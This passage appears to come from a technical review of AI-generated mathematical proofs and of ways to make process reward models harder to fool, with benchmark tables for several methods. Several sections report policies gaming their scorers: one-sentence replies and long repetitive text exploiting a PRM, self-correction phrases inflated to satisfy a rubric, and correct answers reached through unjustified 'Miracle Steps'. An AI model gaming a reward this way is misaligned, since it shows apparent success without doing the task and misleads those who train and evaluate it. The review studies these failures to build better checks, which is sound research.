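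On 26 October, OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Lean had verified the proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the Lean version doesn't cover the written paper's full time bound, but proves a slightly weaker one that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

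Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. The review also covers Anthropic's refutation, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three asked OpenAI for all its raw data and warned against treating their participation as certification.

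OpenAI handled two other results from the same day differently. It released its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves, directly to researchers, but held back the full text of its work on quantum field theory for review by a group under the physicist David Gross. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that a mathematics advisory panel set up by OpenAI advised companies against giving selected people early access. The panel recommended publishing results in scientific repositories, with Lean proofs and an account of how the companies chose the problems.

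AI-written proofs can contain errors even when their main results are right. Nie and colleagues used OSVerify with frontier models to review 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed, and the main conclusions held after correction. The study also describes a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had overlooked in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory.

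A correct proof also doesn't show how often the system that produced it fails. OpenAI said in summer 2026 that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten long-standing problems that its AI had solved. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

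## Tests of ways to build more robust scorers

Lean can't grade a solution that nobody has formalised, so most maths problems still depend on learned scorers. Researchers have tried to make these scorers more reliable by changing their training data and labels, or what they learn to predict.

### Labels that measure success instead of correctness

Monte Carlo labels record whether a policy can still reach the right answer from a given step, so a stronger policy can cause a false step to be labeled correct. For example, the wrong Jeff and Brad solution contains the false step "x = 25". A weak policy continues to 4 × 25 = 100 in all eight attempts, so the step gets a label of 0. A strong policy rejects the step because shares of 25 and 100 don't add up to 100, goes back to x = 20 and answers 80 all eight times, so the same step gets a label of 1.

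*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, from the Qwen team, measures how much this matters by labelling the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judging each step. It trains one PRM on each set of labels and a third on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench and, in the last column, average accuracy on seven benchmarks when the PRM chose among eight solutions.

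| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM with rollout labels did best on school problems and worst on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench it passed 41% of the correct solutions, compared with 97% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. One likely reason is that rollouts from a correct step often fail when the problem is hard, so the PRM learns to treat difficulty as a sign of error.

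Best-of-8 ranked the three PRMs in the opposite order, but the differences are small, and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. The Qwen team explains that best-of-N can hide a PRM's weaknesses because it checks only the final answer. This rewards a PRM for accepting faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and may penalize a stricter PRM for rejecting it. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, Math-Shepherd's PRM found the first error in 14% of them, and the PRM trained on human labels found it in 38%.

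Some PRMs also behaved much like ORMs. For four of the open PRMs the team examined, the final step got the lowest score in over 40% of solutions. If a developer combines step scores by taking the minimum or the product, that lowest score largely decides the ranking.

### Keeping solutions on which rollouts and a judge agree

The Qwen team addresses this by keeping a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. Suppose the strong policy can recover from "x = 25" but not from the later step that gives Jeff 100 dollars. The rollouts place the first error at step 4 and the judge places it at step 3, so the filter drops the solution. With the weak policy, the rollouts also place the error at step 3, so the filter keeps the solution.

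About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on them located errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter reduced the amount of training data but not the labelling work, since every solution needs both kinds of label before the filter can compare them. It may also remove many examples of errors that strong policies tend to repair, even though a PRM still needs to recognise those errors.

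In a larger experiment, the filter reduced three million solutions to 1.5 million. Hard labels clearly beat soft ones on the filtered data, although the two had performed similarly on the unfiltered data. Results got worse as the number of successful continuations required to count a step as correct rose above one.

This work produced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the Qwen PRM used in many of the experiments above. It averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, and in best-of-8 selection it beat majority voting on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.4 points. However, the one-sentence replies in *Reward Under Attack* showed that better labels did not make it safe as a training reward.

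### Showing the scorer similar problems

In *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give the PRM worked examples while it grades. Their system converts the question into a vector of numbers that reflects its meaning, finds similar questions in a database, and adds them and their solutions to the PRM's input. It then looks for steps that resemble the one the PRM is grading, but only in solutions to similar questions, because a symbol such as "p" might stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another.

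For the Jeff and Brad problem, the system might find a question about two sisters sharing 60 sweets, where one gets three times as many as the other. A solution that adds both shares could help the PRM reject "4x = 100". The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench with different kinds of examples.

| Examples provided | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
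| Similar questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Zhu and colleagues retrieved similar questions to address question shift and similar steps to address step shift, but the gains didn't clearly match those purposes. Similar questions helped most on GSM8K, the easiest set, perhaps because close matches are easier to find for school problems. Similar steps helped most on Omni-MATH, the hardest. The comparison groups solutions by problem set, not by the model that wrote them, so it can't show whether the retrieved steps help with an unfamiliar policy's style.

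Zhu and colleagues report an average score of 65.8, the highest among the open PRMs they compared, but they did not include Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which averages 73.5.

### Training against a model that writes errors

A fixed dataset contains a limited range of mistakes, so Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a PRM together with a generator trained to produce errors that the PRM accepts. The generator rewrites a correct step from a MATH reference solution. Its reward is 1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM's reward is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

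Both models start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and are updated alternately, five times each. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct originals, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect the earlier versions' errors. On one problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces and later used a plain average where the solution needed a weighted one.

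A program decides whether a rewritten step is really wrong by comparing it with the reference, using similarity of meaning, matching nouns and numbers, and the order of operations. This comparison could mislabel valid steps. If the generator turns "x = 20" into "2x = 40", the numbers differ but the step is still true. If the program labels it as wrong, the generator earns a reward when the PRM correctly accepts it, and the PRM learns to reject a valid step.

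Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four policies with 12 to 120 billion parameters, sampling up to five versions of each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest other PRM, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. The gains are smaller, about 2.3 and 3.1 points, when calculated from the scores they list for each policy. These scores still support the claim that the method helps with unfamiliar problems. The average gain was 5.2 points on OlympiadBench, while accuracy fell by almost a point on MATH-500, which comes from the same dataset as the training problems.

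They also trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with GRPO on MATH problems, using different rewards.

| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Correct final answers | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Strongest other PRM | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the policy had a chance to exploit the PRM. But the first row may not show single-attempt accuracy, because its results are identical to those the same model got elsewhere in the paper from a vote over five samples.

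The PRM still missed errors where a solution used a theorem without meeting its conditions. It accepted one solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms did not alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where the function was not concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too small to write such errors. Increasing the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters helped more than increasing the PRM by the same amount.

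### Teaching a PRM to rank competing steps

PRISM, the remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose for false positives, changes the training objective. The usual objective treats each step separately. PRISM shows the PRM two possible next steps after the same beginning, one right and one wrong, and trains it to give the right one a higher score. If the scores are r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

$$L=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}} .$$

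PRISM's loss depends only on the difference between the right step's score and the wrong step's score. If the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, the usual objective pushes the wrong step's score hard towards zero, while PRISM only widens the gap. Adding 0.1 to both scores leaves PRISM's loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't give a score of 0.8 a fixed meaning. This could matter in best-of-N, which compares solutions with different beginnings.

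PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the team took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong because they came too early. For example, after "Brad gets x and Jeff gets 4x", the right next step is "5x = 100" and the wrong one might be "x = 20". But "x = 20" is true, so the PRM may also learn to penalise correct solutions that skip a step.

This produced about 220,000 pairs, and the final training used 132,000 of them. The team discarded pairs where the PRM scored the wrong step above the right one, because these were too hard to learn from reliably. But these pairs are also the clearest examples of the errors that search exploits.

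The table shows results on PRMBench for the Qwen PRM and for versions with further training.

| Version | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Usual objective, with the added data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Paired objective, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

PRISM's reported 22% reduction in false positives is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 32%. PRISM also rejects about three times as many correct steps as the original PRM. Agrawal and colleagues argue that such rejections only slow a search down, but this is true only if the scorer never accepts a wrong solution. Otherwise, they also lower the maximum accuracy the search can reach. If half of all steps were wrong, 58% of the steps the original PRM accepts would be correct, compared with 65% for PRISM and 67% for PRISM without the extra rejections.

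The gain did not extend to ProcessBench's combined score. On OlympiadBench, PRISM located the first error in 58.5% of faulty solutions, up from 54.6%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted dropped from 85.5% to 72.6%. Average F1 over the four problem sets fell from 73.0 to 72.3.

In search, PRISM beat the original PRM on maths and coding problems. Its best-of-N gains were largest when a Llama model wrote the solutions, which suggests that it handles step shift better. However, the MATH-500 tests used only 100 problems.

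Agrawal and colleagues also used each PRM as the GRPO reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. Compared with the original PRM, PRISM raised the policy's accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, but lowered it from 5.0% to 4.0% on OlympiadBench. The figures for the original PRM match those in *VeriGate* to the second decimal place, so they probably come from the same run. PRISM made the PRM less harmful as a reward, but the policy's GSM8K accuracy was still far below the 71.1% reached with an answer checker in that study.

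### Linking every step to the final answer

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a scorer to predict h(t), the probability that step t is where the solution first goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t, and the reward for that step, are

$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr),\qquad r_t=\ln\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr).$$

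This is called a conditional reward model. The step rewards add up to the logarithm of S for the whole solution. If 1 − h is 0.95, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.6 for the steps of the wrong Jeff and Brad solution, S ends at 0.05 and the total reward is −2.9. For the sound solution, with values of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, S ends at 0.73 and the total is −0.3. No step's reward can exceed zero, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its total. Ten harmless steps with values of 0.9 would lower either total by about 1.1.

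A product of ordinary PRM scores also penalises padding, yet it failed as a reward in *VeriGate*. The conditional model is trained differently. Its training objective pushes the final value of S up for solutions with right answers and down for those with wrong answers. For wrong answers, it also rewards the model for locating the first error. If step 3 is labelled as the first error, training pushes up the model's estimated probability that the solution first goes wrong there, which is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.81.

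The labels for first errors were important for selection. Without them, best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.0% with 8 samples to 38.2% with 128, whereas with all of them it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%. Labeling a tenth of the wrong solutions raised accuracy at 128 samples to 47.6%. The labels came from Math-Shepherd's rollouts, so even noisy information about where an error occurs seems to help.

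Zhang and colleagues compared their conditional model with an ordinary PRM and with PQM, a method that trains the scorer on how neighbouring steps should rank. All the scorers used the same training data and base model, so the comparison mostly isolates the training objective. In best-of-N, the conditional model's lead was usually small. In beam search with 100 samples, it reached 64.1% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math 7B, compared with 61.1% for the next best scorer. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 41.0%, slightly behind PQM's 41.3%.

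The clearest difference appeared in reinforcement learning without known answers. With the ordinary PRM and PQM, the reward rose quickly while the 7-billion-parameter policy produced long, repetitive text and its MATH-500 accuracy collapsed. This did not happen with the conditional model. The policy trained with it averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for a policy trained only on answer correctness. A large part of that lead comes from AIME 2024, which has just 30 problems. Without it, the averages are 49.6% and 46.4%.

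Under this formula, a reply with one harmless sentence could still earn close to zero, the maximum reward, unless the scorer has learned to treat a missing answer as a failure. The policy did not converge on such replies in these runs, but replies of this kind caused the Qwen PRM's collapse.

### Written assessments and calibrated scores

*R-PRM* is a generative verifier that analyses each step before judging it. Zhang and colleagues object that such scorers need complicated training and more computation. Writing out the reasoning also doesn't ensure a good balance between accepting wrong steps and rejecting correct ones. ThinkPRM and GenPRM, for example, rejected many correct steps on PRMBench.

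*Calibration* means making scores match how often solutions are correct, so that about 80% of the solutions with a score of 0.8 are correct. This helps a developer choose a threshold or compare solutions to different problems. It has less effect on best-of-N. If a scorer gives each solution a single score and recalibration keeps those scores in the same order, the top solution stays the same. Calibration can therefore show that a top score is unreliable, but it does not find a better solution.

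Conditional reward models should produce scores that are more comparable across problems, since S always stands for the same probability. To test this, Zhang and colleagues pooled solutions to different problems and measured how well the scores placed correct solutions near the top, where 1 would be perfect. The ordinary PRM got 0.845 on a school-level set and 0.781 on MATH-500, while the conditional model got slightly higher results of 0.850 and 0.801. The test measures only ranking, so a model could do well on it and still give probabilities that are consistently too high.

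### Rubrics for right answers with faulty reasoning

A *Miracle Step* is a sudden jump to a correct result that nothing in the solution justifies, such as writing x = 1003 after several confused steps. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this and five other kinds of faulty reasoning behind correct answers, including numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

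They suspect that models often remember the answers. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy had to answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely ones for 83% of the problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because easily guessed answers could produce the same pattern.

Their *rubric reward model* grades each solution against a checklist for that problem. For Jeff and Brad, the checklist might require the solution to include both shares in the total. The lucky solution would fail this check at "4x = 100", even though its final answer of 80 is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the checklists and used them to grade sample solutions from 0 to 10. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned to predict those grades.

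This model detected faulty reasoning behind right answers with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a general Qwen3 model told what faults to look for and 0.38 for a 7-billion-parameter PRM. This model's scores were informative but not fully reliable. Reasoning was faulty in 98.2% of the solutions it scored 0, but also in 17.6% of those it scored a perfect 10.

Yuan and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 200 steps, using either correct answers or the rubric model's grades as the reward. They gave each policy up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. The policy trained with the answer reward found at least one solution with a right answer and sound reasoning for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the policy trained with the rubric reward. One such solution was enough for a problem to count, so these percentages don't show how often a single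 attempt succeeds. Across the benchmarks, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

Gemini wrote the checklists, graded the training solutions and judged the final results, so a policy that learned to satisfy Gemini's particular preferences would look better than it was. Yuan and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts, found an F1 of 0.90, and saw no bias towards the policy trained with the rubric reward. They also removed the problems that Gemini answered incorrectly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scorer would work on harder problems.

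Rubrics can also create new incentives. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, tested a related method that gives a whole solution one rubric score. During training, the average number of self-correction phrases per answer from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy rose from 0.9 to 25.4. Zhang and colleagues had treated similar phrases as a sign of better reasoning in their experiment, but a policy may use them only because the scorer rewards them. Xie and colleagues also blame the rubric score for repetitive loops in 48.1% of answers, although by the same test 56.8% of the policy's answers had loops before training.

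Their alternative links each rubric item to a step and compares that step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in other attempts. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 72.5%, up from 69.0% with the whole-solution score. Without the comparison across attempts, accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the policy began to put everything into a single step. Xie and colleagues say that separating the rubric score from the correctness reward removes the incentive to game the rubric. But the method adds the two, so a step that the judge wrongly scores highly can still earn extra reward.

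### Which remedies faced a policy in training

| Method | Shift or pressure tested | Main result | Cost | Policy trained against the scorer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between rollouts and a judge | Harder problems, best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 of 73.5 | Rollouts and a judge's verdict for every step | By other teams, and policies exploited it |
| Retrieved examples | Harder problems, several generators | F1 up from 59.9 to 65.8 | A database search and longer input | No |
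| Adversarial training | Unfamiliar exams, larger policies, step search | About 2.3 points over the next best PRM | Reinforcement learning for two models | Yes, with gains |
| PRISM | Planted errors, another policy's solutions, search | Wrong steps accepted down from 69.3% to 47.1% | More correct steps rejected | Yes, with mixed results |
| Conditional reward model | Up to 128 samples, beam search | No collapse in training without known answers | Labels for first errors | Yes, with gains |
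| Reasoning before scoring | Planted errors | More errors caught, more correct steps rejected | A written analysis for each judgement | Not in the PRMBench comparison |
| Rubric reward model | Right answers with faulty reasoning | Verified coverage up from 26.7% to 62.6% | A checklist from a strong model for every training problem | Yes, with gains |

Most of this evidence comes from the teams that proposed the methods. The main exception is the Qwen PRM, which Agrawal and colleagues reran on ProcessBench. Their F1 scores were within a point of the published ones on all four problem sets. This confirms the released model's accuracy on ProcessBench, but they did not retrain it with and without filtering, so their rerun doesn't show how much the filter contributed. However, the 72-billion-parameter version scored less than half as well on Hard2Verify as on ProcessBench.
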